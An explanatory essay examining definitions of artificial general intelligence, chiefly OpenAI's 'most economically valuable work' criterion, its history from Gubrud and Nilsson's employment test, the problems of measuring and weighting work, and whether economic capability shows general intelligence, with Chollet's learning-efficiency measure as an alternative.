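# Whether AI That Can Do Most Paid Work Counts as AGI, and Who May Declare It

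## What AGI has meant and where the economic definition came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike systems that do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. Researchers agree on little beyond that. The best-known definition based on paid work comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which describes AGI as a system that does most paid work better than people do.

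Suppose one AI system could do most of the work employers pay people to do, including keeping a company's accounts, writing its software and answering its customers. It might still be very bad at things nobody pays for, or need far more practice than a person to learn a new skill. Would it be AGI? And if its developer said it was, would that settle the matter, given that the developer might gain investors or contractual rights by saying so?

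### Two origins of the term

Researchers aspired to build artificial general intelligence before the term existed. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, "grease a car" and "play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races.

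Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, argued that people limit how fast a country can arm because they tire, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars, and that machines able to replace them would remove this limit. Gubrud therefore defined AGI as AI systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human thought. Examples include managing a mine or factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. Such systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in those jobs.

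So the earliest definition was already a test of the work a machine could take over. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which traces the term's history for Google DeepMind, quotes Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military". The omission obscures the test and makes the sentence read more like a general remark about intelligence.

AI researchers got the term from a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested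 "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither of them knew then of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel expresses reservations about the term, since "general" is awkward when no real system is good at everything, and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. The dates are uncertain, as Goertzel remembers coining the term in 2002 and publishing the book in 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

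The term "AGI" caught on after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some researchers felt that their colleagues were spending too much effort on machines that mastered single games, and they used the term to call the field back to its original goal of broadly capable machines, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative used to dismiss everyone else's research as trivial.

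Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, able to solve varied problems in varied settings and to learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. This definition does not involve jobs or wages. Much of the later argument about AGI is over whether to define it mainly by the ability to learn, as they did, or by the ability to replace human workers, as Gubrud did.

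### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

Work returned as the yardstick in 2005, when Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test." To pass it, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do, according to the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that employers actually hand them over, partly because many of today's jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

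MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) listed four possible tests for AGI, from what seemed the easiest to the hardest: a version of the Turing test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a degree at a human university, and Nilsson's employment test. MIRI leaned towards the employment test as a working definition. The article suggests listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, but concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

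OpenAI's 2018 charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This clearly resembles Nilsson's approach, but Nilsson counted how many jobs machines could do, while OpenAI requires them to do the work better than humans and sets a threshold. Almost every term in OpenAI's definition, starting with "most", is open to argument.

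Along with the definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. To keep this promise, someone has to judge how close a rival is to AGI, but the charter doesn't name anyone to do it.

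OpenAI's leaders have not kept to the charter's wording. When Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, announced a new company structure in *The OpenAI Mission* in 2019, they wrote "automated" where the charter has "highly autonomous". This is arguably a weaker condition, since a process can be automatic and still need close supervision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that AGI no longer seemed like a moment in time. His *Our principles*, published in April 2026, restated the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI.

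### How physical work dropped out

Gubrud's example of a mine, Minsky's example of greasing a car, and Nilsson's test all involve machinery and physical labor. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, includes housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper among its sample jobs.

Robotics advanced more slowly than other parts of AI. Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for computers, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox, and programs that could do advanced mathematics still could not fold laundry. As this became obvious, Mitchell told Scientific American, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial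 general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to most of the economically valuable part of that work, such as writing code or accurate prose. In Mitchell's interview with the radio programme Science Friday, roofing, which ChatGPT cannot do, was an example of the work that companies leave out.

Some definitions of AGI explicitly do not require physical ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, uses the term in its briefing paper *AGI* for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even when a project lasts months. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, treats physical skill as making a system more general but not as a precondition for AGI.

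Whether OpenAI meant to exclude physical work is less clear. The charter contains no such restriction, and people are paid for physical work such as roofing. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company did not intend to include physical work. That is thin evidence, because a company can close a division for reasons unrelated to a definition it wrote three years earlier. The choice matters because a system confined to a computer could meet the definition if physical work is excluded but fall well short if it is included.

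### Breadth and level

The phrase "as capable as a human" covers both breadth, the range of things a system can do, and level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but does nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its breadth is close to zero. The first version of ChatGPT had far more breadth and would attempt essays, poems, tax questions and code, but it did many of them badly.

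A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can judge, such as summarising a contract. An occupation, such as being a lawyer, is the whole set of tasks, duties and relationships for which an employer pays a worker. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A percentile ranks a system against a group of people, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than about 90 per cent of them.

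Morris and colleagues classify AI systems as narrow or general and grade each against adults who already have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, they compare a system only with people fluent in English. A general system earns a grade by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks, and may do better or worse on the rest. The general systems below are the ones the group could examine in 2023.

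| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
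| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Level 0, below all of these, is for software that is not AI, such as a calculator. ChatGPT and its competitors were already "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits many existing definitions of AGI, including Legg's, which requires a system to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. They match OpenAI's definition to level 4. If they are right, when two people say "AGI", one may mean a system as good as a middling professional and the other a system as good as the top one per cent.

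A percentile also depends on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whether or not they have practised the skill. A system that drafts contracts better than nearly everyone in that sample might still rank below the average lawyer. Morris and colleagues also did not specify which tasks a general system must perform, or how many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that their scheme has no settled procedure for revising its levels and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

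AI systems have improved a great deal since Morris and colleagues graded them. By December 2026, the strongest can operate a computer for long stretches with little supervision, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. Their abilities are still uneven, or what researchers call "jagged", so we can't tell from a system's proofs or programs how well it would run a hotel. The share of all paid work these systems can do has to be measured separately, and is harder to measure.

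### Why people argue over the label

Forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined. Two forecasters who agree on every technical detail can give dates many years apart if one means AI that matches the typical adult at a keyboard and the other means AI that can do most paid work, including construction. Money has depended on the definition too, because until April 2026, agreements between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft provided for Microsoft's rights to change once AGI was reached. The two companies described AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records that Microsoft has written that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance at all tasks. OpenAI's charter requires only most of the valuable ones.

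Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that governments and the largest technology companies were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while AI researchers still disputed whether the term had a coherent meaning. Some official strategies refer to AGI by name. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI.

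The public argument is now between people who think AGI is already here and people who think the term is empty. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards AGI as little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She denies that general intelligence exists in humans or machines, since different problems call for different abilities that can work against one another. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist. By September, people were making similar claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

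## What "most economically valuable work" measures

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", but it includes no list of that work, no way to weigh one kind against another and no limit on cost. Two people can reasonably fill in these details differently and reach opposite verdicts on whether GPT-6 Astra, or any other system, meets the definition. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work.

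### How much help "highly autonomous" allows

People build every AI system, set it up for a job, give it instructions and review its results. The definition must allow some of this human involvement, or no system would qualify.

The work people do to set up an AI system is easy to overlook. Google's early driverless car steered itself, but MIRI pointed out in 2013 that the company had first mapped almost every road and parking lot in the country in great detail. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, relied even more on its engineers. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, judged that moving Watson into insurance or call-centre support would require significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data.

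A fair way to count such help is to spread the time it takes over the work the system then does. If engineers spend 1,000 hours preparing a system for insurance claims and it then handles 100,000 of them, the preparation comes to 36 seconds per claim. If it handles only 100, the figure is ten hours per claim, which may be more time than the clerks it replaced took to handle one.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives a usable rule for checking how much of a task AI can do. An assessor splits the task into subtasks and judges whether AI could finish each one to a standard that a supervisor or client would accept from a competent worker. A subtask still counts if a person briefly checks the result, as a supervisor would with anyone's work, but not if the person has to revise it substantially. The task's score is the share of working time taken up by the subtasks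 that count. If reviewing a contract takes ten hours and AI can complete the subtasks that fill seven of them, the score is 70 per cent.

This rule works less well where checking is most of the job. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct). Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a safety report. An AI system writes one in a minute, but the engineer needs six hours to be sure it is right. The system has saved 40 per cent of the engineer's time, but the client is paying mainly for the assurance, which still comes from the engineer.

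Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers in each occupation do, by how much of the human contribution is execution. In an audit of 200 tasks, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average ratings of four human coders, who disagreed substantially among themselves. So the distinction between doing and checking is real, but people can draw it only roughly.

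### What it takes to outperform humans

*Pathways to AGI* lists several readings of "humans": the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or many people together. Depending on the reading, an AI may be compared with an average clerk or a leading surgeon.

Cost makes as much difference. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it as cheaply as a human. A system that drafts a better patent application than an attorney, but uses $50,000 of computing where the attorney charges $10,000, would have no customers. It should count in an assessment of what machines can do, but not in a forecast of what will happen to patent attorneys, at least until the price falls. The word "economically" in the charter hints that the system must be as cheap as a human, but it describes the work rather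 than the cost of the system.

"Outperform" is also stricter than the 2025 scoring rule, which requires only acceptable work. A system exactly as good as a competent bookkeeper would satisfy that rule but not a literal reading of OpenAI's definition. A system that matches people on quality will usually beat them on speed or price, so whether it meets the definition will often depend on whether those advantages count as outperforming.

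### More than half of what?

Imagine an economy with 100 kinds of task, in four groups.

| Group | Kinds of task | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine desk work | 50 | 20% | 15% |
| Expert desk work | 20 | 20% | 35% |
| In-person service | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| Physical work | 10 | 25% | 20% |

Suppose an AI system does better than people at all desk work and at nothing else. Desk work makes up 70 per cent of the kinds of task, 40 per cent of the hours and exactly 50 per cent of the wages. If "most" means more than half, the system is AGI by kinds of task but not by hours or wages.

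Counting kinds of task is the weakest of these methods, because the answer depends on how finely the work is divided. Merging the 50 kinds of routine desk work into 10 broader ones would leave the same system covering 30 of 60 kinds, exactly half, though nothing in the economy has changed. Counting hours avoids this problem but treats an hour of filing and an hour of surgery as equal. Measuring by wages comes closest to the meaning of "economically valuable", although wages also reflect licensing rules, bargaining power and how many people have a skill.

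Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, measures work by wages. In his "Economic Turing Test", as *Pathways to AGI* describes it, an AI agent passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. His threshold for "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, is passing for 50 per cent of jobs, weighted by money. The imaginary system would be exactly at that threshold.

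Some kinds of weighting matter much less. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a 2018 exercise in which researchers scored work activities for how well they suited machine learning, then averaged the scores for each occupation. Weighting the tasks within an occupation by importance gave almost the same results as weighting them equally, with a correlation of 0.986. This finding applies to one older measure, on which occupations differed little to begin with. It has no bearing on how to weigh whole groups of tasks against each other, which determines whether the imaginary system passes.

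### Which work counts

Minding a child counts as economically valuable work when a nursery worker does it, but national income figures leave out the same work done unpaid by a parent at home. Suppose the imaginary economy also has unpaid care equal to half of all paid hours. Desk work then falls from 40 to 27 per cent of total hours. If we price the care at the average hourly wage for in-person service, desk work falls from 50 to 35 per cent of total value. Including unpaid care therefore puts a system that was on the threshold far below it.

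*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a related complaint against Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures AI by the share of human jobs it can do. The test covers visible, paid jobs and ignores unpaid and unnoticed contributions, though every job includes some. A receptionist may calm an anxious visitor or notice that a colleague is ill, and neither is likely to appear on a task list. A system can therefore complete the whole list and still leave part of the job undone.

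Excluding physical work has the opposite effect. The imaginary system's share of hours rises from 40 to 53 per cent, and its share of wages from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The system now passes on every measure with the same abilities as before.

The measure also depends on whether "work" means tasks or whole occupations. If every occupation consisted of eight desk tasks and two that required a person in the room, a system that outperformed people at every desk task would cover 80 per cent of tasks but no whole occupation. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that predictions of the share of jobs AI would displace ranged from 9 to 47 per cent. A major reason was that some researchers assumed whole occupations would be automated and others only specific tasks. The predictions are far too old to apply to current AI, but counting tasks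 would still give a different result from counting occupations today.

Cash machines took over one of bank tellers' best-known tasks, but the occupation survived. The economist David Autor, quoted in Slate Star Codex, writes that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to around 550,000 in 2010. The labour force also grew over those years, so this was hardly a boom for tellers.

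Finally, the charter uses the plural "systems". The plural could simply refer to a type of thing, as in "cars that run on electricity", in which case each system has to meet the definition by itself. It could also allow a collection to qualify together, with one program for accounts, another for driving and a third for translation. MIRI called an imaginary bundle of narrow programs like this "Kludge AI", and denied that it would have general intelligence. On the collective reading, the software industry as a whole might satisfy the definition even if no single product came close.

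### Nilsson's more exact version

Nilsson addressed several of these questions in his 2005 paper, thirteen years before the charter. He counted a job once machines could perform it "acceptably", a standard close to the 2025 scoring rule's.

Nilsson (2010) wrote in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that he meant every kind of job people get paid for, from unskilled labour to management. He took the sample jobs in his lecture slides from a public list of more than 1,500. In *The Future of Work*, he described the goal of "strong AI" as automating all the tasks humans can perform, "cognitive as well as physical".

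In the abstract of his 2005 paper, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued against building a special-purpose machine for each job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, as employers teach new staff. A bundle of narrow programs would not meet his goal, but the fraction of jobs automated would not by itself show which approach someone had used.

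He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. In the extract that Foresight Institute reproduces, he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs. That is a fair reply if it refers to humanity as a whole, but MIRI conceded that probably no single person could do them all.

Nilsson held that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most paid tasks. It does not follow that any machine able to do most paid tasks has human-level intelligence, and in 2010 he was careful to write that human-level AI implies "at least" the ability to do what we now pay people to do. OpenAI's charter uses this consequence of human-level AI as its definition of AGI.

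Nilsson later added a threshold. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, an interviewer asked him when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. He replaced the question with one about when AI would do around 80 per cent of jobs as well as humans or better, and gave a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also raised the standard of performance from "acceptably" to "as well or better".

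A commenter on the interview pointed out that it still wasn't clear how to count jobs. If each job title counts once, a job with a single worker, such as flossing horses' teeth, has the same weight as nursing. If jobs are weighted by the number of people who do them, the weights change as machines take over jobs. This second problem also affects OpenAI's definition, and it is more serious than the choice of which column in a table to use.

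### Why the target moves

The table uses wages from before anyone used the AI system. Suppose employers start using it, the price of desk work falls by 80 per cent, and people buy the same amount of everything as before. The value of desk work falls from 50 units to 10, while the rest of the economy stays at 50. Desk work's share of the total therefore falls from half to 10/60, or about 17 per cent.

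In general, if the automated work starts with a share s of total value and its price falls by a fraction d, its new share is s(1 − d)/(1 − sd). The share shrinks as d grows, so the cheaper the system makes the work, the further it gets from doing "most economically valuable work". If the price falls by 90 per cent instead of 80, desk work ends up at 9 per cent of total value.

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that once a technology outperforms people at some work, that work becomes less valuable and people mostly stop doing it. They find other things to do, often things nobody could have imagined. A thousand years ago, few people could have guessed that so little of the population would farm, or that others would be rheumatologists and financial controllers. Togelius thinks it preposterous to say that a technology would outperform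 us at work we invented in response to it.

He also thinks the definition is tied to one time and culture. A language model sent back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, could give advice but could not milk a cow or bring in the harvest. An economy in which nearly everyone does farm work can support only a few advisers.

In 1900 agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers, and by 2000 it employed 2 per cent, largely because of machines. Tractors and harvesters are far better than people at what was once the largest part of all work. But they don't outperform humans at most economically valuable work today, because most of the value now comes from other work.

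Togelius's objection contains two separate claims. The claim about falling value depends on how much more people buy when the price drops. If they bought twice as much desk work in the example, its share would be 20/70, or 29 per cent. If they bought five times as much, its share would stay at 50 per cent. People do not eat five times as much bread when it gets cheap, but they might well want five times as much software or legal advice.

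A good deal of history supports the claim about new work. According to the MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020), more than 60 per cent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not been invented in 1940. But the machines behind this history each did a narrow range of things, so people could move to work the machines could not do. An educable system of the kind Nilsson wanted might learn the new jobs as quickly as people did. Togelius is right that "most economically valuable work" has no stable meaning while the economy is changing, but his inference that no technology could keep up with the changes is less well supported.

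### Ways to hold the target still

The simplest repair is a fixed task list. It would cover all the work done in one year, say 2025, and permanently weight that work by the year's hours and wages. Statisticians similarly measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. In the example, desk work stays at 50 per cent however cheap it becomes. MIRI's idea of setting a vocational exam for each job on a list would work with this approach, using existing exams such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence.

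A fixed list also shows how much a technology matters to the people who are about to live through it. Someone in 1800 who learned how little of today's economy is farm machinery would wrongly conclude that it would be unimportant. A list of the work people did in 1800 would have been a much better guide.

A fixed list of jobs becomes easier to meet as it ages. Machines now do much of the work of 1800 better than people did, and if a collection of systems can qualify, ordinary mechanisation might have produced "AGI" generations ago. The definition therefore needs to use a list from a recent year and require a single system to do the work. Even then, the test would not show whether the system could handle jobs that appear after that year.

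Another fix is to look at labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The argument is that if AI did most of the valuable work, most income should go to the owners of AI, and labour's share should fall well below half. One advantage of this measure is that governments already collect the figures.

Labour's share of income works poorly as a measure in the example. If we count only payments for the work in the table, the owners of the AI system receive 10 and workers receive 50 after the price falls, so labour's share is 83 per cent. If the displaced desk workers then find new work worth 30, it rises to 89 per cent. Labour's share would barely reflect an AI system that can do everything a person can do at a computer, almost for free, because people who do physical work would still be scarce and well paid. The measure can also overstate what AI can do, since labour's share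 can fall when rents rise or when a few firms gain the power to charge more.

There are other reasons to watch labour's share. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) calls it the "Turing Trap" when people without power have no way to improve their position. Falling wages could be a warning sign of this powerlessness, but that doesn't make them a test of what AI can do.

The third option is to measure after the economy has adjusted. AI would have to do more than half of the valuable work that exists once prices have settled and people have moved to new jobs. Tractors fail this test, as they should. The test also answers Togelius's objection, because a system could pass only by taking on much of the new work as well as the old, or by doing work that people wanted far more of once it became cheap.

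This is the most demanding version and probably the nearest to what people picture when they hear "AGI". But nobody can apply it on the day a developer announces a new system, because the adjustment could take decades and an estimate made in advance would rest on guesses about which jobs people will invent. The result also depends on people's tastes. If they still prefer human nurses, teachers and musicians, and pay for them with what they save on desk work, AI's share could stay below half indefinitely even though it could do all the work.

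A recent fixed list with stated weights is the best of these for judging a particular claim at a particular time, because other people can repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Adding a sample of jobs that appeared after the list was drawn up would cover some of the work it misses.

### Feasibility and adoption

Each of these measures also requires a choice between feasibility, meaning that AI could do the work, and adoption, meaning that employers actually use it. AI Impacts advises forecasters to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to exclude tasks that require the worker to be human, such as serving on a jury. Nilsson also preferred feasibility, and it is the more natural reading of "outperform", since a system can be better than people at a job without being used to do it. Labour's share of income measures adoption, as does a profit target such as the $100 billion figure in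 leaked Microsoft and OpenAI documents.

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, puts the distinction into a mathematical model. Let A stand for the capability of AI. The share of tasks it could do is

q = 1 − e^(−βA),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100 per cent as only the hardest tasks remain. The cost of replacing one unit of labour is

m = m₀e^(−γA),

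which starts at m₀ and falls as AI improves. The constants β and γ determine how fast each of these changes. Employers have a strong reason to switch once m has fallen to the level of the wage, and actual adoption then climbs gradually towards the ceiling that q sets.

As a made-up example, if β and γ both equal 1 and AI starts out costing four times the wage, AI can do half of all tasks when A reaches 0.69, but it still costs twice as much as a worker. It matches the wage only when A reaches 1.39, by which time it can do three-quarters of all tasks. In this example, "AGI" defined as the ability to do most work at any cost would arrive well before employers had a financial reason to use it.

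Song then derives falling profits from the assumption that only human labour creates new value. On that theory, AI would create no new value however much work it did. Readers who reject the assumption can still accept the first half of the model, which distinguishes feasibility from adoption.

Price is only one obstacle to adoption. OnLabor's *Why AI might not take your job just yet* adds regulation and culture. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI affects the economy only as it spreads, which takes decades, so even real AGI would not cause an economic shock. If that is right, a system could meet OpenAI's definition when it is released and barely change employment figures for years.

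People may also keep jobs that machines do better. Foresight Institute cites David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. If computing power is scarce, a firm will use AI where the AI's advantage over people is largest, perhaps in designing drugs, and keep paying people to answer the phone, even though the AI would do that better too. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that a system fails to outperform people. A firm may also replace its staff with a worse system because it costs much less, so high adoption doesn't prove that a system outperforms them. To find out, someone has to give people and the system the same work and compare the results.

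## Whether doing most work shows general intelligence

Suppose an assessor gives people and an AI system the same assignments from a recent list of paid work, and the system does better on most of them. On a reasonable reading, the system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. That doesn't settle whether it has general intelligence, because the definition is about results, and "intelligence" usually refers to whatever produces them.

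### The argument from work to intelligence

The argument for "yes" has three premises:

1. Paid work draws on a wide range of mental abilities, such as reading, calculating, planning, remembering and understanding other people.
2. A system that outperforms people at most paid work must have these abilities, or equivalents that achieve the same things.
3. Having these abilities or their equivalents is what "general intelligence" means.

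If all three are true, a system that outperforms people at most paid work is generally intelligent.

A system could do most paid work yet lack some of the many abilities that work as a whole needs. For example, it could meet this standard with very little understanding of other people if the work it couldn't do included managing staff, calming patients and minding toddlers.

People have been wrong before about which abilities a machine's performance requires. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involved reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning, and many people assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Then Deep Blue became the best player in the world by searching through possible moves, and researchers learned almost nothing about human thought from its success. The AI researcher François Chollet explains the mistake in *On the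 Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we can safely infer that the person is intelligent. We can't infer this about a machine that acquired its skill in a different way.

Still, a shortcut that works for chess is useless for accountancy. The more varied a system's work is, the less plausible it is that the system uses a separate shortcut for each task. The argument from work is therefore much stronger than the old argument from chess, though someone might still be able to supply all the shortcuts one at a time.

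### Four test cases

Doing most paid work could be sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, both or neither. It is sufficient if anything that does most paid work must be generally intelligent, and necessary if nothing can be generally intelligent without doing most paid work.

Suppose a company writes a thousand specialised programs, one for payroll, one for radiology reports and so on, and puts them behind a single chat window that passes each request to the right program. Customers see one system that does most desk work better than people. But when a customer needs something that none of the programs covers, the system can't work out what to do. It can plan deliveries and staff rotas, for example, but has no general ability to plan. Chollet describes an engineer who solves a problem from an IQ test and writes the solution down as a program. The program is no more intelligent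 than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof, because the engineer did all the thinking. The same is true of the thousand programs, so they count against the claim that doing most work is enough to show general intelligence.

A defender of the argument could reply that the human mind may also be a collection of programs, which is roughly what Marvin Minsky believed. Some large AI models are partly like this too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that these models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. So having parts can't by itself disqualify a system. The problem with the thousand programs is that they cannot combine to do a job that nobody wrote a program for.

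A single system that does 80 per cent of today's paid work but cannot learn a job invented next year would also count against the claim that doing most work is enough for general intelligence, because it has a wide range of abilities but cannot add to them. An assessor using this year's list of work would pass it, and its inability to learn new jobs would be slow to show in the economy. The MIT Work of the Future Task Force's figures for jobs invented since 1940 imply a turnover of about 1.2 per cent a year. At that rate, a system that could do none of the new jobs would still be doing more than half of all work 30 years later.

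Conversely, suppose a system could learn anything a person can but cost fifty times the wage. Hardly any employer would use it, so it would fail the economic definition if "outperform" takes price into account. Even if price does not count, it might fail on its first day, since it could be capable of learning plumbing without yet knowing how to do it. Yet it seems generally intelligent, and a price cut would not make it more so. This case is evidence against the view that a system must meet the economic definition to be generally intelligent.

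An ordinary person can do few jobs today, but with a few weeks' training a healthy adult could work on a till or an assembly line, and jobs like these employ a great many people. The share of work one person could learn to do therefore depends on whether we count workers or job titles. OpenAI's charter, however, requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No single person could outperform the people who already do that work, so the charter's definition, read literally, excludes every human.

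The ordinary person is the strongest of these cases because such people exist. If they are generally intelligent without being able to do most work, then that ability isn't necessary for general intelligence. The cases against its being sufficient are weaker because nobody has built the thousand programs or the system that cannot learn, and it may be impossible to build either well enough to do most work.

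### AGI as a kind of product

Some people would accept all this and still keep the economic definition. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. She thinks that scientists now explain intelligence better as a range of separate capabilities, and that "general intelligence" refers to nothing real.

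The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* replies that AGI might be a poor scientific concept and still be a clear product category, like the word processor. Processing words isn't a single scientific capability. Typewriters did some of it, and employers still pay people to do other parts. But everyone knows what a word processor is, and the machines transformed secretarial work without taking over all of it. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that does enough mental tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

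Whether AI can do most paid work is the right test for some purposes. A government planning for mass unemployment has no reason to care whether a single AI system or a thousand separate programs cause it. It can also ignore a system that can learn new jobs but costs fifty times a worker's wage, because that system would put hardly anyone out of work.

But this defence gives up the claim that AGI is a kind of intelligence. People who hear that AGI has arrived tend to infer that the system could cope with unfamiliar problems, learn new professions and perhaps make discoveries, but a successful product need not be able to do any of these things. The blog post itself warns against extrapolating the idea of general intelligence to future machines. The defence also makes AGI depend on customers. If a machine counts as AGI only once people use it instead of hiring workers, a licensing rule or a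 strong trade union could delay AGI without changing anything about the machine.

### Chollet's measure: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet proposes instead to measure how little knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. Skill alone is a bad measure because a developer can increase it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving the system huge amounts of practice.

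OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet points out that, with enough data, even a very crude program could master a video game by looking up the most similar situation on record and copying the move that worked. Adding more records would make the program more skilful but no better at handling anything outside them.

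His formal definition has many terms, but its core, leaving out some of the weighting, is

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of D / (P + E).

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has at the start. E stands for experience, the relevant information it receives while learning. D is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that a learner could not get by fitting the training examples alone. Chollet defines all three using algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

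Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new task, and D is 0.6 and P is 0.1 for both. The first needs 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.1), or 3. The second needs 0.7, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.75. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task. If the training examples already cover every situation that can arise, D is zero, so the score is zero however well the system performs.

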